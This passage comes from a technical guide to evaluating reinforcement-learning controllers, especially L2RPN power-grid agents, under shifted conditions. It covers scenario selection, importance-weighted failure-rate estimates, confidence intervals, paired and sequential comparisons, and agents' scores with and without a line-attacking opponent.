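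### Interpolation and extrapolation

A test scenario can fall within the range of conditions the policy trained on or outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) based an early benchmark on this distinction. The benchmark tests interpolation, which means performing well when the environment's parameters are similar to those in training, and extrapolation, which means performing well when they are different.

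The benchmark has three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to travel 20 metres, the settings are:

| Version | Motor power | Torso density | Joint friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Random | 0.60 to 0.90 | 750 to 1,250 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Extreme | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

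In the Random and Extreme versions, every episode draws new values from these ranges. Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, with 15,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes. Their interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on Random. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates for three pairs of training and test versions: Deterministic to Random, Deterministic to Extreme, and Random to Extreme.

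Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded 78% of the time when trained and tested on the Deterministic version, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. On Hopper, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. But testing outside the training range isn't always a problem. When balancing a pole on a cart, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation.

The extrapolation score is hard to interpret because two of its three parts come from agents trained on a single setting. A low score may reflect the lack of variety in training more than how far the test conditions are from the training ones. The Random-to-Extreme result is the relevant one for a team that already trains on varied scenarios.

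Some settings are harder for any agent, which also affects the comparison. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the Deterministic version would struggle on Random and fail on Extreme. An agent trained on Extreme and tested on new Extreme episodes can serve as the reference controller.

The Extreme version moves every parameter out of range at once, so it never tests a very heavy torso with ordinary friction. The opposite problem can occur on the grid, where the training set may contain windy weeks and weeks of high demand but no week with both. A windy week of high demand is then new to the policy, even though the wind and demand are each within the training range. A tester should therefore check combinations of conditions as well as the range of each one.

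*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the terms differently, with interpolation referring to states that the agent could reach but its own policy would not lead it to, and extrapolation to states that it could never reach. Starting the grid controller from a workable topology that it never chooses itself would test interpolation in this sense, with no change in weather or demand.

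### Grading a shift from mild to severe

One shifted test set can show that a controller fails under certain conditions, but not how far conditions can move before it fails. To measure that, the tester needs a series of test sets in which a single quantity changes gradually.

1. **Define the quantity.** The tester measures it in the same way in the training and test scenarios.
2. **Keep other conditions the same.** Where possible, each step uses the same weeks, starting states and environment seeds.
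3. **Choose levels inside, at the edge of and beyond the training range.** Results inside the range show whether a later drop has anything to do with leaving it.
4. **Run a reference controller at every level.** Its scores show how much harder the scenarios become.

The share of renewable power is a natural quantity for the grid. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, the design of the 2022 L2RPN competition, calculate the share of each type of generation k as

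$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_k}\sum_{t} \epsilon_{g,t}}{\sum_{g \in G}\sum_{t} \epsilon_{g,t}}$$

where $\epsilon_{g,t}$ is the power that generator g supplies at step t, $G_k$ is the set of generators of type k, and G is the set of all generators. Because this is a total, it can hide large swings. If production is the same every day, a week with 20% wind throughout has the same share as a week with 10% on six days and 80% on the seventh. The second would probably put far more strain on the lines, so the tester should also record the peak.

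The 2022 competition went much further along this scale, with less than 3% of electricity from fossil fuels. But its results can't be used as the severe end of a series that begins with the 2020 grid, because the organisers also enlarged the network and added batteries.

Changes of the same numerical size may not be equally severe. In an experiment from Robust-Gymnasium, PPO controlled a simulated two-legged runner and earned 5,751 points without noise. According to Wibowo and colleagues' comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the score to 901 when applied to observations and to 3,790 when applied to actions. Because 0.10 may be a much larger disturbance to observations than to actions, these figures do not show that the policy generally handles bad sensors worse than bad motors.

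Labels such as "easy" and "hard" can also cover different kinds of change. In RL-ViGen's robot-arm tasks, the easy version changes the background. The medium version adds moving lights and a new colour for the arm, and the hard version adds a video playing in the background. A fall in performance from easy to medium could come from the moving lights or the arm's new colour.

A mild test may not separate two controllers. On the robot-hand tasks, SGQN and PIE-G succeeded 73% and 71% of the time with a small camera movement, and differed widely only with the severe movement. A driving agent trained with SRM scored about 92 under training conditions and 90 in mildly changed weather, but 45 in severely changed weather and 13 on new road layouts.

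The tester should report the score as well as the percentage lost. In the severe weather, SRM lost 51% of its training score and another method, DrQ, lost only 40%. But DrQ started at about 38 points and ended at 23, roughly half of SRM's score.

When scenarios come from a random generator, it can be hard to say how the training and test sets differ. Azad, Kim and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* by writing football scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios. Each program specifies where players may start, how the players outside the agent's control behave and what earns a reward, so a tester can compare the training and test programs line by line to see what has changed. The simulator draws specific values for each run. In one test scenario, a midfielder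 runs to a point in the penalty area and crosses the ball to a randomly chosen teammate.

### The L2RPN adaptability track

The adaptability track of the 2020 competition tested one shift, a change in the share of renewable power. It used a grid with 118 substations, larger than the one in the robustness track. Entrants received training data for five energy mixes, ranging from 10% to 30% renewables, and knew what each mix was. The final test used four unseen mixes: 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. The first three tested interpolation, while the last was slightly above the training range.

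The seven weeks that no agent finished were all in the 27% and 32% mixes, with none in the 17% or 22% mixes. Marot and colleagues later judged that three of the seven, two at 27% and one at 32%, were probably infeasible because they began with so many overloads that no controller could have prepared for them. The other unfinished weeks they describe were all at 32%, and they thought these looked very tough but possible. This implies that five of the seven were at 32%, and that the only unfinished weeks at 27% were the two judged probably infeasible.

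The agents therefore seem to have interpolated well and struggled just beyond the training range, which is how the organisers interpreted the result. But a grid with more renewables is also harder to run. In the tough 32% weeks, a large amount of renewable power had to leave one substation through lines with limited capacity, and sometimes lines in the south of the grid overloaded at the same time. An agent trained on 32% weeks might have failed too. The organisers had no such agent, so they can't tell whether the agents struggled because 32% was outside their training range or because those weeks were harder.

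The second-placed entry was an expert system with no learned policy, which simulated topology changes from an ordered list of 200. It scored 49.3, against 51.1 for the winning reinforcement-learning agent. If the learned policies had badly overfitted to the training mixes, one might expect the expert system to have beaten them clearly. The result is weak evidence against such overfitting, because the expert system's designers may have used the training data to choose the 200 actions, and the leaderboard averaged all four mixes.

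The test was also small, with 24 weeks, an average of six for each of four energy mixes. The two impossible starts at 27% reflect a change in starting state, so they are little help in judging how agents handled the energy mix. Marot and colleagues suggested filtering out such weeks in future. A tester could also keep them in a separate set for studying difficult starts.

Using the same weeks for every energy mix would make the test more informative. The organisers generate their time series with Chronix2Grid, a program that takes weather, consumption and power plant data as inputs. A tester could keep the weather and consumption data for one week, change only the plants, and produce versions of that week at 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. If a controller passed the first three and failed the fourth, the failure would be much easier to attribute to the energy mix.

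### Three ways to pick the scenarios

After choosing what to change and by how much, a tester usually still has many more possible scenarios than they have time to run. How they select scenarios determines what the resulting failure rate means.

| Method | How it selects scenarios | What the failure rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from expected use | At random, in proportion to how often the conditions will occur | How often the controller will fail in use |
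| Stratifying by difficulty | A set number from each of several groups, such as easy, medium and hard | How often it fails in each group |
| Searching for failures | An algorithm proposes scenarios that it expects the controller to fail | How often the search finds a failure |

**Sampling from expected use** is the only one of these methods whose plain average estimates the failure rate in use. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write this rate as

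$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$$

where X is a scenario drawn from the conditions of use, Z is the remaining randomness, and c is 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it survives. The difficulty on the grid is knowing the distribution of X. Past weeks represent the past, so an operator who expects twice as much wind power should sample from simulated weeks that include it.

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions, saved at different points in training, of a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36 against each other.

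**Stratifying by difficulty** ensures that a small test contains some hard scenarios. The 2019 grid competition used two easy, six medium and two hard scenarios, graded by which baselines could finish them. According to Marot, the overloads in the medium scenarios could come from either peak demand or high renewable production.

Suppose a controller survives both easy scenarios in a set like this, fails one of the six medium ones and fails both hard ones. Its failure rate on the test is 30%. If 85% of weeks in use are easy, 14% medium and 1% hard, the estimate for use is very different:

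$$0.85 \times 0 + 0.14 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 3.3\%$$

This calculation is valid only if the tester draws scenarios at random within each group and knows how common each group is. With hand-picked scenarios, as in the grid competitions, the organisers can compare agents but can't calculate how often they would fail in use. The groups also depend on the baselines, since a week in which one expert system fails may be easy for a controller that works differently.

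**Searching for failures** is much faster when the aim is to find weaknesses. Early versions of a policy fail often, so Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a second network that predicts the probability that a policy will fail from a given starting condition. To test the finished policy, the search draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

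They tried the search on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on the humanoid, where it meant falling. They tested five agents on each task, and the table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| | Random testing | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A random test of the same length would have had about a one in fifteen chance of finding no failures, and most teams test for far less time than they train.

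A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed in others.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate in use

The learned search found one humanoid failure in about 33 attempts, whereas the same policy failed once in 110,000 attempts under ordinary conditions. The rates differ because the search runs many more of the rare conditions in which the humanoid falls.

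A tester can correct for this if the probability of choosing each scenario is known both in the search and in ordinary use. Let $p_X(x)$ be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the search. The corrected estimate after n tests is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if test t ended in failure. The ratio reduces the weight of scenarios that the search selects too often. Suppose a grid controller fails in half of all storm weeks and never in calm ones, and storms make up 1% of weeks. Its failure rate in use is 0.5%. A search that picks storms 90% of the time would see it fail in 45% of tests. Each of those failures has a weight of 0.01/0.90, or 1/90, and 45% divided by 90 is 0.5%.

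To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs a search that draws scenarios at random with known probabilities, rather than always taking the worst of a batch. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the sampling probability q(x) is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, provided that f, the predicted failure probability, is accurate. A scenario with 100 times the failure probability of another is then over-sampled by a factor of ten. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, their method needed 750 episodes in driving and 15,000 with the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 when sampling from $p_X$.

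The correction can go wrong if the search includes too few tests of some type of failure. In the storm example, calm weeks make up 99% of use but only 10% of the tests, so a single failure in a calm week would have a weight of 9.9 and could change the estimate greatly. If the search included no calm weeks, their failures would be missing from the estimate however many tests it ran. Uesato and colleagues' method also depends on the finished policy failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. A tester can guard against both problems by running some random tests alongside the search.

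Many newer stress tests do not allow such a correction. Uesato and colleagues restricted their search to conditions that could occur in ordinary use. In Robust-Gymnasium, an adversary can instead replace the agent's observation with a false one, within set limits. One version gives a large language model a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and the model returns the false observation. Nobody knows how often a real sensor would produce that sequence of errors, so the numerator of the weight, $p_X$, is unknown. Such a test can show that a policy is vulnerable within the chosen limits and supply examples for repair. The tester should report the results with those limits and the number of attempts, separately from any estimate of how often the controller will fail in use.

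## How many scenarios and random seeds a verdict needs

A controller that averages 45 points on 24 test weeks would get a different average on another 24 weeks, on the same weeks if the opponent attacked at other times, or after being retrained from scratch. Before drawing a conclusion, a tester needs to know roughly how large each of these changes is and which extra runs would reduce it.

### Three sources of variation

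A policy's test result depends on which scenarios the tester drew, the randomness within each run (set by the environment seed) and the randomness in training (set by the training seed).

| What the tester adds | Variation between scenarios | Randomness within a run | Randomness in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scenarios | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| More environment seeds on the same scenarios | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
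| More training seeds, tested on the same scenarios | No effect | Reduces it | Reduces it |

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out the arithmetic for scenarios and repeated runs. They had two robots open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves, with each arrangement serving as a scenario. With K scenarios and J runs of each, the variance of the average score is

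$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}} + B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}$ is the variance between scenarios in the controller's true average, and B is the variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink B/J towards zero, but the variance can't fall below $\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}/K$. Only more scenarios can lower that floor.

Running 24 weeks with 30 environment seeds each does not give 720 independent scenarios, because every seed reuses the same weeks. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) tested grid agents this way, and their average scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points across seeds. Averaging over 30 seeds gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. This error reflects only random events within those 24 weeks, and a new set of weeks could change the average by much more.

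The number of independent scenarios that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{KJ}{1 + (J-1)\,r}$$

where r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. If r is one half, the 720 runs are worth about 46 independent scenarios, and no number of extra seeds could raise that above 48. A tester who can afford 720 runs and has enough weeks should run 720 weeks once each.

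Results within a single run can also depend on each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robots, each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit. On the grid, the topology that a controller sets on Tuesday is still in place on Wednesday, so a week should count as one result. Counting it as seven would make the results look more precise than they are.

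Whether training seeds matter depends on the claim. An operator deploying one finished controller needs to know how that controller performs, so other training seeds don't matter. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to run each method with several seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to calculate the number of training runs for such a comparison.

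*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it little. On two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

In one set of test results, *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) lists survival times only for the training seed that did best on the validation scenarios. This fairly describes the selected agent, but a reader can't tell how often the method would produce one as good.

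### An interval for the completion rate

The completion rate is the simplest result to put an interval around, because each scenario either succeeds or fails. If a controller completes k of n independent scenarios and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot policies, runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

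with z = 1.96. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Weeks completed | Completion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 24 | 75% | 55% to 88% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 180 of 240 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

With ten times as many weeks, the interval is about a third as wide. Many robot studies are at the imprecise end of this range or beyond it. With five successes in ten trials, the interval runs from 24% to 76%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers stated how many real trials their main result was based on.

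### When no scenario fails

Suppose a controller completes all 24 weeks. If its true failure rate is p, it has a probability of $(1-p)^{24}$ of doing so. The largest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 11.7\%$$

A controller that has blackouts in nearly one week in eight could therefore have passed. The same equation gives how many weeks without a blackout are needed for a stricter limit.

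| Failure rate to rule out | Weeks needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If none of n test weeks fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who may otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety. If one week fails, the tester needs 473 weeks in total to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same confidence level.

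Published bounds can differ slightly for the same data. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% as the lowest plausible success rate, using a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided calculation above would give 86.1%.

Even a 1% weekly failure rate is high for a power grid. If weeks are independent, a controller with that rate has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without a blackout.

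All these figures assume that the scenarios are independent random draws from the conditions the tester wants to know about. The bounds can be badly wrong if they aren't:

- **Hand-picked weeks.** An agent that completed all 24 of the L2RPN organisers' hand-picked weeks would have done something impressive, but the 11.7% bound would not apply to ordinary operation.
- **Related weeks.** Suppose the 24 weeks come from six cold spells of four weeks each, and a controller that survives one week of a spell always survives the other three. The test then contains six independent results, and the bound rises to 39%.
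- **Repeated weeks.** Ten weeks with 30 environment seeds each make 300 runs. If the week alone determines whether the controller fails, 300 clean runs leave failure rates of up to 26% plausible.

When failures are too rare for this much random testing, the weighted search described earlier can estimate the rate with fewer runs.

### Comparing two controllers

Competition scores vary widely from week to week. In a simple model, a controller scores either 0 or 80 points each week with equal probability. The standard deviation is then 40 points, and the average over 24 weeks has a standard error of $40/\sqrt{24}$, or about 8 points. If two such controllers face separate sets of 24 weeks, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 11.5 points. The averages would have to differ by about 23 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

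Running both controllers on the same weeks usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard week lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the exact effect:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two controllers' scores across scenarios. Adapting Gläßer and colleagues' sample-size formula gives the number of scenarios needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ:

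$$n \ge \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the week-by-week difference. For two controllers with a standard deviation of 40 points:

| Correlation between scores | Standard error of the difference, 24 weeks | Weeks needed to detect a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as with separate weeks) | 11.5 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 126 |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 63 |

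Sharma measured much higher correlations, from 0.68 to 0.99 across 22 shared seeds, in an economic simulation that compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. With one training objective, the basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The two policies were versions of the same system, so results from grid controllers with different designs will probably be less correlated. If one controller does well in winter and the other in summer, the correlation may be negative, and pairing then makes the comparison less precise.

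For completion rates, the tester counts the weeks that only one of the two controllers completes. Suppose A completes 12 of 24 weeks and B completes 18. These totals can arise in different ways:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both complete | 12 | 8 |
| Only B completes | 6 | 10 |
| Only A completes | 0 | 4 |
| Neither completes | 6 | 2 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 3% | 18% |

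The last row comes from McNemar's test. If the controllers were equally good, each week that only one of them completes would be like a coin toss. With b such weeks for one controller and c for the other, the exact test in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In case 1, B wins all six tosses, which is fairly strong evidence that it is better. In case 2, it wins ten of 14, which could easily be luck. The completion rates alone can't distinguish the two cases. The formula also shows that the test can't reach the 5% level unless the controllers' outcomes differ in at least six weeks.

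Repeated runs in the same scene should not be counted as independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a robot policy with and without a correction, three times in each test scene. McNemar's test would treat the three repeats as independent, so the paper used a method that keeps repeats from the same scene together.

Using the same environment seed for both controllers can increase the correlation further, but less reliably than using the same weeks, because the L2RPN opponent's attacks depend partly on what each controller has done.

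Gläßer and colleagues' formula for a fully paired test has no scenario term because they assume each scenario makes the task harder or easier by the same amount for both robots. That is too optimistic for controllers with different strengths, so it is safer to calculate the variance from the observed week-by-week differences.

Their results also show that a few scenarios can be misleading. Over all the shelf arrangements, one robot opened 88% of drawers and the other 64%. But the better robot opened only 65% in one small subset, and the worse one opened 71% in another, so comparing those two results would have ranked the robots in the wrong order.

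Detecting small differences between policies takes far more runs than most studies have. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than ten percentage points. That is too few for independent trials on a single task. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

Rare failures require even more test weeks. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 independent weeks per controller. In the best case for pairing, the better controller fails only in weeks when the other also fails. Their results then differ in one week in 100, so the tester would still need about 600 weeks to see the required six differences.

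### Averages, profiles and resampling

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how to summarise scores across many tasks when each task has few training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to imitate typical studies, which have three to 20. The median score, which most papers reported, varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, and they recommended three alternatives.

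The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. A few extreme scores can't dominate it, and it varies less between samples than the median.

The interquartile mean is a poor measure when failures matter most. With 24 weeks and one run of each, it drops the six lowest scores. A controller that scores 80 in 18 weeks and blacks out in the other six therefore has an interquartile mean of 80, the same as one that scores 80 every week.

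**A performance profile** shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ. For N runs on each of M tasks,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where the indicator is 1 if run n on task m scores above τ and 0 otherwise. On the grid, x could be survival time, and the height of the curve just before the final step would be the completion rate. If two profiles cross, one controller may black out less often but sooner when it does. The profile keeps the failures that an interquartile mean discards. But a 1% failure rate lowers the curve by only one percentage point, and a test of 24 weeks will usually contain no such failure.

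**A bootstrap interval** estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and calculates the average or another statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

Agarwal and colleagues resampled training runs separately within each game and kept the 26 games fixed. That works for a benchmark meant to measure performance on only those games, but the same method on the grid would estimate uncertainty for only the 24 test weeks. To account for new weeks, the tester should resample whole weeks together with all their repeats, as *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* did with its scenes.

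A comparison of training methods needs to resample training seeds as well as test items. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resampled seeds first and then test items within each seed. It had only three training seeds, which can form ten different samples, so its intervals are approximate. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, while ten runs were usually enough.

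The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval for the failure rate when there are no failures. If all 24 weeks were completed, every resample also contains 24 completed weeks, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If one week had a blackout, 36% of resamples would leave it out. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used bootstrap intervals for average scores but Wilson intervals for its success rate. When all 50 training runs succeeded, the Wilson interval was 92.9% to 100%.

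For safety-critical tasks, the textbook chapter *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result and the average of the worst few per cent alongside the overall mean. These measures capture failures directly but use very little of the data. The worst 5% of 24 weeks is about one week, so one unusually difficult week could determine the result.

### Stopping a comparison early

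Robotics researchers have recently tried to reach a decision with fewer trials. An ordinary test requires fixing the number of trials in advance, because checking the result after every trial and stopping once it looks significant makes a false winner more likely. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP for comparing two policies' success rates. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false positive, usually 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the planned trials. After each trial of both policies, the tester uses STEP to decide whether to declare either policy better or continue testing.

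In one experiment, two policies folded a towel with success rates of 56% and 92%, and STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each policy, instead of the planned 50, to tell them apart. A smaller difference required more trials. One policy succeeded 68% of the time with few distracting objects and 59% with more, and 100 trials in each condition were not enough to tell whether the difference was real. The researchers estimated that a confident decision would need a limit of 500.

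The towel trials used only five starting positions, each repeated ten times. So, as with repeated grid weeks, the result is good evidence about those positions but weaker evidence about new ones.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded scores between 0 and 1. On the grid, the score could be the share of the week that a controller survives. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of runs:

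$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi\,(r_B - r_A)\right]$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes X. The method adjusts ξ using only earlier results. If B is no better than A, X does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester therefore stops and declares B better when X reaches 20. If B survived every full week, A always lasted 40% of the week, and ξ stayed at 0.5, each week would multiply X by 1.3 and the test would end after 12 weeks.

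Scoring runs with partial credit can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In simulated robot tasks with a budget of 2,000 runs, N-SCORE needed 598 runs using partial credit, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. N-SCORE also distinguished reinforcement-learning algorithms on standard control tasks, usually within 100 episodes of each. The hardest pair it could distinguish took 267 episodes, and it could not distinguish two algorithms that both scored close to the maximum.

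When a tester compares several controllers, the risk of a false positive grows with the number of pairs compared. For four algorithms, Snyder and colleagues divided the 5% risk among the six possible pairs, which makes each comparison stricter and slower.

A higher average survival time does not always mean fewer blackouts. Suppose controller A completes half its weeks and collapses immediately in the others, while controller B always collapses 60% of the way through. B has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, so N-SCORE would eventually favor it, although it never completes a week. A grid operator's test should compare how often each controller completes the week, which takes more trials when failures are rare. In one simulated task, one policy succeeded 3% of the time and another never did. STEP needed 225 trials of each to tell them apart with a 1% risk of a false positive, and it would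 need about as many for two controllers that fail in 3% and 0% of weeks.

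## Running the same agents on a second test set

A tester can run finished agents, without retraining them, on a second test set that differs from the first in a known way. If all the agents' scores drop by about the same amount, the second set is probably just harder. If some drop far more than others, those agents depend on something that the first set happened to provide.

L2RPN made such a test possible in 2020 by holding two similar competitions, one with the World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI) and a later one with NeurIPS. The only major difference between the WCCI competition and the NeurIPS robustness track was that the NeurIPS track had an opponent. Omnes and colleagues ran four of the top agents and two simple baselines on both test sets.

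### How the opponent chooses its time and target

The opponent's daily four-hour attack is equally likely to start at any time of day, and the controller can't reconnect the line until the attack ends. Attacks therefore leave the grid one line short for up to 28 of the 168 hours in a week.

The line is also random, but the probabilities depend on the state of the grid. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the current in line i at time t as a share of its thermal limit, and let $\alpha_i$ be the line's average value of ρ. The probability of attacking line i is then proportional to

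$$\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\alpha_i}$$

Without $\alpha_i$, most attacks would fall on the few lines that are always busy. Dividing by the average shifts attacks towards lines that are busier than usual. In an invented example with ten lines, line A is at 60% of its limit, which is normal for it, and line B is at 45%, above its average of 30%. The other eight lines are at their usual levels. Line B has a weight of 1.5 and the others each have a weight of 1, so the opponent has a 14% chance of attacking B and a 10% chance of attacking A, although A is closer to its limit.

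The formula is a compromise between making attacks dangerous and spreading them fairly evenly. Omnes and colleagues wanted the even spread so that attacks would be realistic and entrants couldn't easily predict them. A trained opponent might have found more damaging attacks, but training one would have required reliable and varied agents for it to play against. A good score on the second set therefore shows that an agent is robust to this opponent, but a stronger one might still beat it.

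The shift was also milder than it may sound. The organisers let the opponent attack only the ten lines that sometimes go out of service for maintenance, because agents already had to cope with those outages. The WCCI agents' own competition had not included the sudden loss of one of these lines.

### The scores on the two sets

| Agent | Competition it came from | WCCI set, no opponent | NeurIPS set, with opponent | Points lost | Share of score lost |
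|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.7 | 39% |
| rl_agent | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.2 | 14% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.6 | 18% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.1 | 67% |
| Line-reconnecting baseline | | 25.75 | 10.76 | 15.0 | 58% |
| Do-nothing baseline | | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | |

The lujixiang agent came first on the WCCI set but third on the NeurIPS set, 16 points behind rl_agent. A team that chose an agent by its WCCI score would have picked one that performs much worse than rl_agent when lines fail.

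Omnes and colleagues note that lujixiang had already failed one scenario on the WCCI set, where it ranked first, and that its high average came from better management of energy losses. The scoring scale lets an agent average well despite a blackout. An agent that scores 90 in nine weeks by cutting losses and 0 in a tenth, because it has a blackout as early as the do-nothing baseline, averages 81. That is slightly higher than the 80 earned by an agent that completes all ten weeks at the reference cost. In the NeurIPS competition, according to Marot and colleagues, no agent won the points available for extra energy savings, so savings could do little to make up for blackouts.

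The background section's method for dividing a score drop gives a rough estimate of how much of each drop was due to difficulty. rl_agent is a suitable reference because it was a strong agent in the competition with the opponent. If its loss of 10.2 points measures the added difficulty, brittleness accounts for about 1 point of binbinchen's loss, 19 of lujixiang's and 29 of zenghsh3's. The estimate for zenghsh3 is the least certain because that agent started 13 points below rl_agent. These figures probably understate the time lost to blackouts, because an unattended grid is likely to collapse sooner under attack, which makes a score of zero easier to beat.

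The 2.5-point lead that lujixiang had over rl_agent on the WCCI set is small enough to be luck. For the NeurIPS set, the official scores give a partial check, because the organisers ran the same three agents. The agents scored 59.26 (rl_agent), 46.89 (binbinchen) and 44.62 (lujixiang). The order is the same, but binbinchen's lead over lujixiang is 2 points instead of 7, so second and third place could easily have been reversed. In both runs rl_agent beat lujixiang by about 15 points, so the difference in how many points the two agents lost is better established than the change of leader.

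### Whether training against the opponent explains the difference

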